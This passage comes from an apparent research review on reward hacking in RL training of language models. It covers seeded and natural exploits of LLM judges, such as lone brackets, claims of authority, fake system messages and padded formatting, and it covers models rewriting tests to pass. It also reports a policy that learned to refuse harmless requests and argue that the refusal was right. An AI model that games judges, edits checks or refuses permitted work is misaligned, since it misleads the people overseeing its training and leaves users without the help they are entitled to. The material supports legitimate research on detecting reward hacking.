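A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that its developers fine-tuned to check answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own responses, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. Because the policy almost never wrote a lone bracket before seeding, testing the judges on its ordinary answers could not reveal this weakness.

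The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. The team therefore built six new starting policies with only two patterns each. The two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners.

In one of these runs, the judge accepted a claim of authority (an advanced method shows that the answer is correct) on 61% of problems. It accepted an empty proof (known theorems show that the answer is correct) on 90%. After fine-tuning, 2.13% of the policy's responses were claims of authority and 0.59% were empty proofs. With 256 responses per step, the exposures were

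$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

The acceptance rate alone would favour the empty proof. Exposure favours the claim of authority, which the policy did exploit first, from step 60. The other five runs went the same way:

| First exploited (exposure) | Other pattern (exposure) | Predicted onset (90% range) | Actual onset | Later onset of the other pattern |
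| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim of authority (3.33) | Empty proof (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 | None |
| Claim of authority (3.37) | Empty proof (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Lone bracket (4.33) | Reasoning phrase (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Lone bracket (4.55) | Reasoning phrase (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Empty proof (3.23) | Fake system message (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 | None |
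| Empty proof (3.66) | Fake system message (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 | None |

The claim of authority and the lone bracket beat competing exploits that the judge accepted more often. The policy initially produced the empty proof less often than the fake system message, but the empty proof still won because the judge accepted it three times as often.

These six runs are good evidence that both factors matter, but the team chose clear-cut cases. They trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 2.5 and was also at least 1.3 times the next highest. They dropped another pair of patterns because sampling error made it too uncertain which one should win. It is still unknown how well exposure predicts the winner when the top two exposures are close.

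### When exploitation began

Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, a line fitted to the logarithms of onset and exposure had a slope of −1.03. The simple gradient model predicts a slope of −1, which means that doubling the exposure halves the time to onset. Lyu and colleagues explain the relation by saying that onset comes after a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, which a pattern with twice the exposure initially accumulates twice as fast. The patterns had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded responses by onset.

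The number is only approximately fixed, since 804 is more than three times 234. The winners also received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate their initial exposure implied, because training made them more common before the recorded onset.

In the six runs with two patterns, every onset fell inside the 90% range predicted from this line, but the ranges were wide, with the upper end about three and a half times the lower end. All six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A pattern may spread faster when it has one planted competitor instead of 13. If so, the constant in the formula depends on what else the policy is producing.

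No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached an onset in the main runs. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level, and the policy exploited one in 12 of them. It exploited nothing in the eight runs without such a pattern. But 1.92 is only the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main runs, and other training settings would probably change it. Even in this setup, the policy exploited patterns with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 in three of the two-pattern runs, after it had begun exploiting another pattern.

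### The dose test

The direct test of dose gave a weaker result than the test of exposure. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, each dose covers 112 combinations of run and pattern:

| Seeding dose | Combinations with exploitation |
| --- | --- |
| 0% (three control runs) | 0 of 42 |
| 0.3% | 0 of 112 |
| 1.2% | 2 of 112 |
| 4.0% | 7 of 112 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but its p-value is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 limit. The test had little power because all nine cases involved only four patterns, so even the most favourable outcome could not have given a p-value below 0.017. Most of the combinations also had no realistic chance of exploitation, since half used easy problems and a quarter used the judge that accepts almost nothing. On hard problems with the three vulnerable judges, the exploit counts at the three doses were 0, 2 and 7, each out of 42.

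The patterns also compete with each other. Once one appears in most of the policy's responses, the others can't spread much, so each run produces one or two onsets at most. A pattern seeded at 1.2% may have failed only because another seeded at 4.0% spread first. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often a dose of 1.2% would lead to exploitation on its own. Measuring that would require seeding a single pattern in each run and varying the dose across runs.

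### Repairing one flaw, and later takeovers

To imitate a developer who repairs a judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, which was not the one the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, and it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. When a judge has several flaws with similar exposures, repairing the worst one evidently delays exploitation very little.

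The pattern with the highest remaining exposure won in three of these four runs. The prediction failed for the fake system message mentioned earlier, which had almost no advantage over the average response. Correcting exposure for the average acceptance rate did not fix the prediction, because the corrected score favoured the empty proof but the claim of authority won. Those two patterns had exposures of 2.15 and 2.04, and the two-pattern runs had excluded pairs that close.

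Exposure predicts which pattern appears first but not which one lasts. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had its onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Another pattern also had a later onset in two main runs and one run with a blocked pattern. In all six cases, the later pattern had a higher acceptance rate than the one before it.

GRPO's comparison within groups explains why. At the start of the example above, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses, so claims of authority (61% accepted) and empty proofs (90%) both scored above average. Once claims of authority made up most of the responses, the average approached 61%, so they had almost no advantage left, while an empty proof still had one. GRPO can reinforce empty proofs only if the policy still writes them occasionally. In one of the two runs with this pair, the policy had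 stopped writing empty proofs, and it kept claiming authority.

The bias's strength and discoverability therefore matter at different times. A judge that nearly always accepts a pattern can still be protected if the policy rarely produces that pattern at the start of training. But a less reliable pattern may spread first and displace the honest answers that were competing with the stronger one. A developer who measures exposure only once, before training, would miss this.

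### Hard and easy problems

The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems. Before fine-tuning, it solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In seven of twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.016, or 0.031 after correction for several tests). On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

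Lyu and colleagues point to the size of the advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted response was therefore 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages would still differ, at about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

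The ratio of 2.6 explains only part of the difference. Dividing the exposure of 9.4 by 2.6 gives 3.6, which was enough for exploitation on hard problems. The rest of the difference is probably because a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response. On easy problems the judge already accepted more than 60% of responses on average, so a pattern could be rewarded many times without becoming more common.

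The two sets also contained different mixtures of problem collections, and the team did not train on sets from a single collection. But the difference in acceptance rates persisted when they looked at one collection alone, so difficulty is still the most likely cause.

Easy tasks don't necessarily offer the same protection when the reward is graded. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by an AI training company, describes runs in which Llama-3.2-1B wrote short texts under constraints such as a fixed number of sentences. The reward combined a score for the constraints with a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the policy had to meet every constraint to score at all, which it almost never did, the word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when the only constraint was one the policy already met, and 77 steps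 when the policy was steadily improving on seven constraints.

The easy task did not protect against the exploit here because the word earned extra reward even when the text was already perfect, whereas a trigger that fools a checker adds nothing to a perfect answer. The company reports one figure per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### One per cent of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

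Seeding can also happen by accident, when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of another model that sometimes cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number game in which the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it may edit both, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers always know whether a passing response solves the original puzzle, because the true answer is easy to check.

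Eight models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six improved at the game instead.

They then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 190 of the examples (1.2%) were cheats. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but some began cheating during further reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

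Contamination of about 1% was enough for cheating to become the dominant behavior in some models but not in others. When the team repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout, so the contamination caused the cheating, not the fine-tuning itself.

A further test varied the dose. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and then trained each by reinforcement learning. At 5%, cheating spread most slowly in all three. The final rates differed more between models:

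| Model | Final cheating rate at 5% | Final cheating rate at 10% and 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |

For Llama, the dose affected only the timing, as the simple gradient model predicts for a shortcut with a lasting gain. For the two Qwen models, the dose also affected how far the cheating had spread by the end of the run, though longer runs might have removed that difference.

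The concentration of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 cheats among 2,000 examples, but stayed below 20% after about 190 cheats among 15,599. The larger dataset also gave the model more honest examples to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning with no seeding, but only about 19% of the time after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats. The other 95% of the examples taught it to solve the puzzles, which may explain the difference, since a model that can solve them has less to gain from cheating. Fine-tuning on a contaminated dataset can therefore reduce cheating in a model that would have learned to cheat by itself.

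### Runs without seeding

Without seeding, the 14 patterns in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues were extremely rare. The original policy wrote 174,760 responses, and only 19 showed any of them. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that won a main run. The policy exploited nothing in the three control runs. In another run, which trained the original policy against a judge known to be vulnerable, only 5 of 76,800 responses showed a pattern.

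EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, had the same difficulty with programming tasks. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the training settings, the mix of flaws and the number of attempts. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits in these runs were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with mistakes that the tests had missed.

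A model's ability to exploit a checker only partly determines how often it does so unasked, which is what the starting rate measures. The team fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%.

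The null result doesn't hold for all models and tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov report that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b reliably learned to exploit a varied set of coding tasks through reinforcement learning alone. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, could pass programming problems by redefining the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses, which is about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step. It still discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

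If the starting rate had stayed constant, the policy would have made only about 20 attempts in that time, far fewer than the 234 to 804 rewarded responses that preceded the onsets in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Differences in the training settings could explain this. Wong and colleagues trained a small set of added weights at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, while Lyu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. The prompt also mentioned the test function by name, which makes the loophole easier to find by chance. The number of rewards needed for an onset in one setup therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

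*SimHack* (2026) likewise finds, in general terms, that the starting policy's cheating rate isn't enough to predict the onset, which also depends on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings the same in all their runs, so they could not measure the effect of changing them.

Prime Intellect varied the starting rate without any fine-tuning, by rewarding words that the policy already used at different rates in stories about an ancient forest:

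| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but the time increased much less than in proportion to their rarity. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but spread only four times as fast. This may be partly because some words fit the story more easily than others. A forest story can easily include a copper key, but "Tuesday" calls for a different kind of story, and rewarding it also changed how often many other words appeared.

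The company's conclusion that a policy can exploit the word no matter how low its starting rate goes beyond the evidence. All the starting rates in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 sampled stories and "copper" twice. Rates based on so few cases are very imprecise. The 14 answer patterns of Lyu and colleagues, even combined, were also about 15 times rarer than "Tuesday".

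### What seeding can show about discovery

Seeding shows that the starting rate has a causal effect, because rotating the doses changes the rate of a given pattern while the judge stays the same. A comparison of natural patterns could not show this, since they differ in many ways at once. Seeding also shows what happens after a policy has begun to produce an exploit, but it reveals little about how the policy would start producing it without seeding.

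Fine-tuning a policy on examples of an exploit can affect which exploit it ends up using. In Khalifa and colleagues' number game, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on o4-mini's cheats almost always rewrote the test. The 3-billion-parameter model, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never did so and instead changed the target, often after several honest combinations had failed. The models also differ in size, but the contrast suggests that seeding a policy with one exploit may hide the one it would otherwise have found.

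The first exploits may also be accidents. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and examined the reasoning behind successful exploits of other kinds. Early in training, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no words like "cheat" or "bypass". The model had apparently been trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the checker. Later in training, only 32 of 192 exploits lacked such words. The experiment used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so ordinary training may go differently. But if ordinary training does start with accidental exploits, fine-tuning on a dataset of deliberate ones skips that stage.

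A gentler way to seed exploits is to teach the model about them without showing examples of their use. EleutherAI trained a Qwen3-8B model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, on documents describing how to fool the group's flawed checkers. When the prompt asked for exploits, the model succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original. It favoured the same three kinds of exploit as the original and did not pick up the more difficult ones in the documents. Reinforcement learning led to almost total exploitation within tens of steps when the training problems contained many flaws of those three kinds, but not when such problems were scarce. An average starting rate can therefore be misleading if the exploits are concentrated on a few kinds of problem.

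As a side effect, this training reduced the share of problems the model solved honestly from 15.3% to 7.9%. With fewer honest successes, an exploit stands out more within its group, so the rise in exploitation may have come partly from this loss of ability, not only from the higher starting rate.

The patterns Lyu and colleagues planted were also unusually simple. A lone bracket replaces the whole answer and contains no mathematics, so it can't occur more often in good answers than in bad ones. The CHERRL triggers differed in how much they tended to accompany good answers, which exposure doesn't measure.

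Exposure is useful only for patterns that someone has thought of and can count. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, Lyu and colleagues can conclude with 95% confidence that its exposure is at most 0.19. To find rarer exploits without enormous samples, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, EleutherAI estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion this way, when the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The method missed the accidental exploits, which don't begin with reasoning about exploits.

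## Training runs against flaws that nobody planted

When researchers plant neither the flaw nor the exploit, training results vary widely. In one experiment, the policy kept collecting rewards for wrong programs without getting measurably worse. In others, it drifted towards long, padded answers or abruptly learned a style that fooled the judge. Almost no researchers set the strength of the flaw in these runs, and some never measured it. The runs are therefore better evidence of what natural exploitation looks like than of how it depends on the flaw's strength.

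### A test suite that accepts some wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 programming problems with two different rewards, using five runs of 400 steps for each. The problems come from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. So few tests let some wrong programs pass, and a wrong program that passes once passes every time. One reward used these original tests. The other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. Before collecting any data, Zhang chose the main comparison and set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 points.

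Zhang also measured the leak before training, by having the model write 16 solutions to each of the 250 problems. A problem's leakiness was the share that failed the extra tests among solutions that passed the original ones. This share was about 15% over all problems, but the leak was concentrated in 77 of them. During training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded solutions to those 77 problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the rest.

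The leak raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but when Zhang scored both groups of models on 292 other problems with the extra tests, they differed by only 0.2 points. The 90% interval runs from 0.4 points in favour of the leaky reward to 0.7 points against it. That is well within the margin of 1.5 points, but the margin is generous for such short training. Both groups had improved by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.7 would be about a third of that gain.

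The leak didn't grow either. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of rewarded solutions failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. Two other small models showed no growth over 400 steps or in later runs of 800 steps, although a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in one of the longer runs.

The leakier a problem was before training, the larger the share of its rewards that went to failing programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). This mostly shows that the same problems kept leaking, rather than a dose-response effect. If greater initial leakiness led to more exploitation, the leakier problems should have become leakier still, and on average they did not.

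### Why a leak can raise the score without harming the model

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and none of the three tests contains a repeated number. A program that sorts the list and takes the second-to-last entry will pass, although it gives the wrong answer for 3, 5, 5. If three programs in a group of eight are correct, one makes this mistake and four fail the tests, GRPO gives all four passing programs an advantage of +1. The reward is too high because it counts four successes instead of three. But training strengthens each correct program as much as the wrong one, so the reward does not move the policy from the correct solution to the mistake.

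Mistakes of this kind also have little in common. Zhang examined the largest persistent leak and found 55 wrong programs, all different. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of errors, and a search for signs of cheating found none. An error such as mishandling repeated numbers is rewarded on very few tasks, unlike the words that Egashira and colleagues planted. Training mostly suppressed such narrow errors in the tiny model of Li, Pandey and Chen.

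Flaws in the original tests explain only part of the leak. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and concluded that 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that reject correct code or use inputs the task doesn't allow.

The protection is weakest on problems that the policy rarely solves honestly. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed them. Any lasting harm from this should show on new problems that leak in the same way. On such problems, the Qwen model trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the one trained with the extra tests, but a second model trained with the original tests did 1.4 points better than its counterpart. Five problems accounted for 60% of the Qwen result, so neither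 difference is strong evidence.

### A weak rubric judge and a stronger panel

A judge that scores long answers against a rubric makes many small decisions about each answer, so several errors can raise the same answer's score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as fulfilled. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

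Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to accept. They call a new credit wrong if all three panel members reject it.

| Questions | Judge | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Wrong share of new credits during training | Change in overall quality (scale of 1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Weak | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% | −2.26 |
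| Medical | Strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The error rates in the third column are shares of all criteria, including those the answers really met. They would be higher as shares of unmet criteria.

The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so the policy was collecting more undeserved reward. The rising share of wrong credits doesn't show this by itself, because the share also rises when real progress slows and correct credits become rarer, even if the number of errors stays the same. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, explains that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount adds a constant gap between the two score curves, so it can't cause the gap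 to widen.

Exploitation in these runs was gradual and had no clear onset. In the medical run with the weak judge, 39% of new credits were already wrong at the first measurement, and the panel's score peaked at step 250. The policy's score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, peaked at 0.293 around step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise of 25 percentage points in wrong credits, though their panel scores peaked at steps 200 and 400.

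The policy didn't converge on one trick. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause and found three types of about equal size:

- The judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. If a criterion asked for two warning signs, for example, one might be enough.
- The judge credited something that the answer only implied.
- The judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

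The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for the strong judge, which made about a seventh as many errors. This is the closest of these cases to a single natural flaw at two strengths.

Within each subject, the judge with more errors at the start led to more exploitation and a larger drop in quality. Between subjects, the pattern reversed. The weak judge wrongly accepted almost twice as many criteria on science questions as on medical ones, yet the wrong share rose by 12 points on science and 26 on medicine, and quality fell less on science. The science run started at 63%, so it had less room to rise, and the questions and rubrics also differed. As with planted errors, the judge's error rate alone predicted the damage poorly. With two judges per subject and one training run each, there are too few results to show the shape of the curve relating error rate to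 damage.

### A flaw in the rubric itself

The last column of the table shows that quality fell even with the strong judge. The scores in that column come from judges that compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without seeing a rubric. On the medical questions, the panel models preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't.

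The cause seems to be the rubrics, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalises errors or unwanted content. In the medical runs, answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one. After training with the strong judge, completeness rose by 1.07 points on the seven-point scale, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to see whether the effect disappeared.

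The problem was largely invisible on HealthBench. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain there, probably because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about 76% of their weight rewards responses for what they include. HealthBench shared a flaw with the training reward, as Arena-Hard did in the CHERRL experiments. A panel that applied the rubric perfectly wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its measure of real quality would have the same omissions as the rubric.

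### One run out of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a much more abrupt case, found by accident in 16 GRPO runs that combined four models with four mixtures of training data. On factual questions from the HotpotQA collection, GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers to SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions that was not in the training data.

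Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, stayed at about 5% on SimpleQA for roughly 400 steps. Its SimpleQA score then climbed to about 95% within the next few hundred steps, while its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

The policy had not learned the answers. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its responses, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The untrained model's responses contained it 8.0% of the time, a difference of two questions, so training hardly changed real accuracy. GPT-4o clearly overestimated the policy's accuracy, but the size of the overestimate is unclear because Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of responses in this sample when the training curve had reached 95%.

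The policy's formatting had changed to include headings, bullet points and sections of invented background. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. GPT-4o graded the same responses five times with almost identical results, so the error was systematic and the policy could learn to cause it.

To estimate the bias, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat responses from models that had not exploited the judge, without changing their content, and then graded them again. Acceptance rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 when a newer model did the reformatting. These figures may be too high, because a capable model could have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Checking how many reformatted responses contained the correct answer would have settled this. The figures may also understate the effect of the style that the policy found. When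 GPT-4o reformatted that policy's HotpotQA responses, acceptance fell by 4 points, so the policy's style seems to have worked better than ordinary tidy formatting.

The mixtures of training data provide an unplanned test of coverage, because the flawed judge for factual questions scored none of the prompts in one mixture, 40% in the second, 45% in the third and all of them in the fourth. Exploitation occurred only in the fourth, as one would expect if coverage matters. But only one of the four models trained on that mixture exploited the judge, and a single case occurring at random among the 16 runs would fall in that mixture a quarter of the time.

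Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and reports no further hacking in many more runs. The shorter prompt may be more robust, but a flaw that was exploited in only one of 16 runs could easily go unexploited in later ones. Even if the new judge were just as vulnerable, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no hacking in 20 more runs.

### Judges that imitate another judge

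In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built judges whose flaws should come only from imperfect learning. Their reference, or gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results.

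Every policy trained against a judge that scored directly ended in severe reward hacking, across judge sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

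Agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, did not predict which judges would fail:

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's verdict on the trained policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct score, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
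| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge equally often but had opposite results. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will judge the unusual answers that training will find.

The high scores in the last two rows are also misleading. Under the reasoning judges, the policies' scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rapidly. The Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. It did this in all of the 100 or so responses that Liu and colleagues inspected. The trick fooled the gold judge, even after several changes to the judge's instructions, and it also fooled GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing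 part of Arena-Hard, above several far stronger models.

In this second kind of failure, the small judges had the same weakness as the gold judge, possibly because they had learned to reason like it, so imperfect learning can't explain the failure. The gold judge was supposed to provide the clean reward, and a gap between its scores and a small judge's would normally reveal exploitation. Because both judges had the flaw, the gap stayed small while the policy became useless. The small judges' agreement with the gold judge can't measure the strength of the flaw here, since a perfect copy of the gold judge would have had the flaw in full.

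### When exploitation began, and how suddenly

The step numbers below are only roughly comparable, because the batch sizes differ and each team looked for a different sign of exploitation.

| Runs | Signs of exploitation | Pace | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky test suite | Wrong programs rewarded from the start | No growth in 400 to 800 steps | Five seeds in each of three model families, three in the longer runs |
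| Weak rubric judge | Wrong credits from the first measurement, panel score peaks at steps 200–400 | Gradual | One seed, three policy sizes for medical questions |
| GPT-4o comparing answers | Around step 400 | Most of the rise within a few hundred steps | One run |
| Imitation judges, direct score | Later with larger judges | Gold score rises, then falls | Three policies |
| Imitation judges, copied reasoning | Steps 700–1,000 | Slow, then rapid | Three policies, with the strongest effect in one |

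The starting rate could explain much of this pattern. Ordinary answers often satisfy a criterion only partly, and small models often write programs with minor mistakes, so the judges were rewarding errors from the first step. Models rarely refuse a harmless writing request and then argue at length that the refusal was right. Such responses would have to spread from a very low starting rate, and in the simple gradient model their frequency would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that exploitation of rubric and model judges depends on discoverability. But nobody counted how often the untrained policies wrote these refusals, or how often Qwen3-4B used the winning format before step 400, so the exploits' late onset is still the main evidence that they were hard to find.

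Partial credit may also matter. An answer can gain a little from each loosely met criterion, so a policy can exploit a rubric judge in small steps. A refusal probably scores worse than a normal answer unless it comes with the persuasive text. Training would then discourage refusing until the policy happened to produce a refusal and the persuasive text together. A planted keyword doesn't have this obstacle, because the first response that contains it earns the full bonus.

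Part of the suddenness may also come from how the change was measured. Su's curve shows how many answers the judge accepted, not how many had headings. If the style fooled GPT-4o only when it was nearly complete, it could have been spreading for hundreds of steps while the score stayed flat. Counting headings in saved responses from steps 100, 200 and 300 would show whether this happened.

For natural flaws, it is unknown how much the onset of exploitation varies between identical runs. Only the experiment on the leaky test suite used several seeds per setting, and exploitation never grew there, so there was no onset to compare. Su's case also gives no reliable rate, because the sweep was written up only after one run looked broken, and sweeps in which nothing strange happens are rarely reported.

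To plot a dose-response curve, an experimenter would have to vary the strength of a natural flaw over several levels and hold everything else fixed. Zhang's experiment comes closest, but it compares only the full leak with a nearly repaired suite. Repairing the tests for a quarter, half or three quarters of the leaky problems would provide the levels in between. With rubric judges, an experimenter could assign a chosen share of the prompts to the strong judge and the rest to the weak one. To separate the strength of the flaw from how easily the policy finds it, the experimenter would also need the exposure that Lyu and colleagues calculate, which is hard to measure in advance if the flaw involves a style or argument that nobody foresaw.

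## How large and how entangled the biases of real reward models are

The planted bonuses are several times larger than the score difference that current reward models give for a typical difference in length. Most other natural biases can't be compared with the bonuses this way, because the published tests report how often a reward model scores a biased response higher, but not how much higher. The tests show that real biases are entangled with each other and with quality. As a result, correcting one bias can strengthen another, and a feature can become more common even if the reward model slightly penalises it.

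### Measuring a bias without training a policy

To measure a reward model's bias, a researcher takes a response y, makes a version y′ that differs in one feature, and compares their scores. Over N prompts, the effect of the feature is the average difference

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(x_i, y_i') - R(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

If the two versions are equally good, Δ is the counterpart of a planted bonus α. If the feature makes the answer worse, an accurate reward model would give a negative Δ, so even a Δ of zero indicates a bias.

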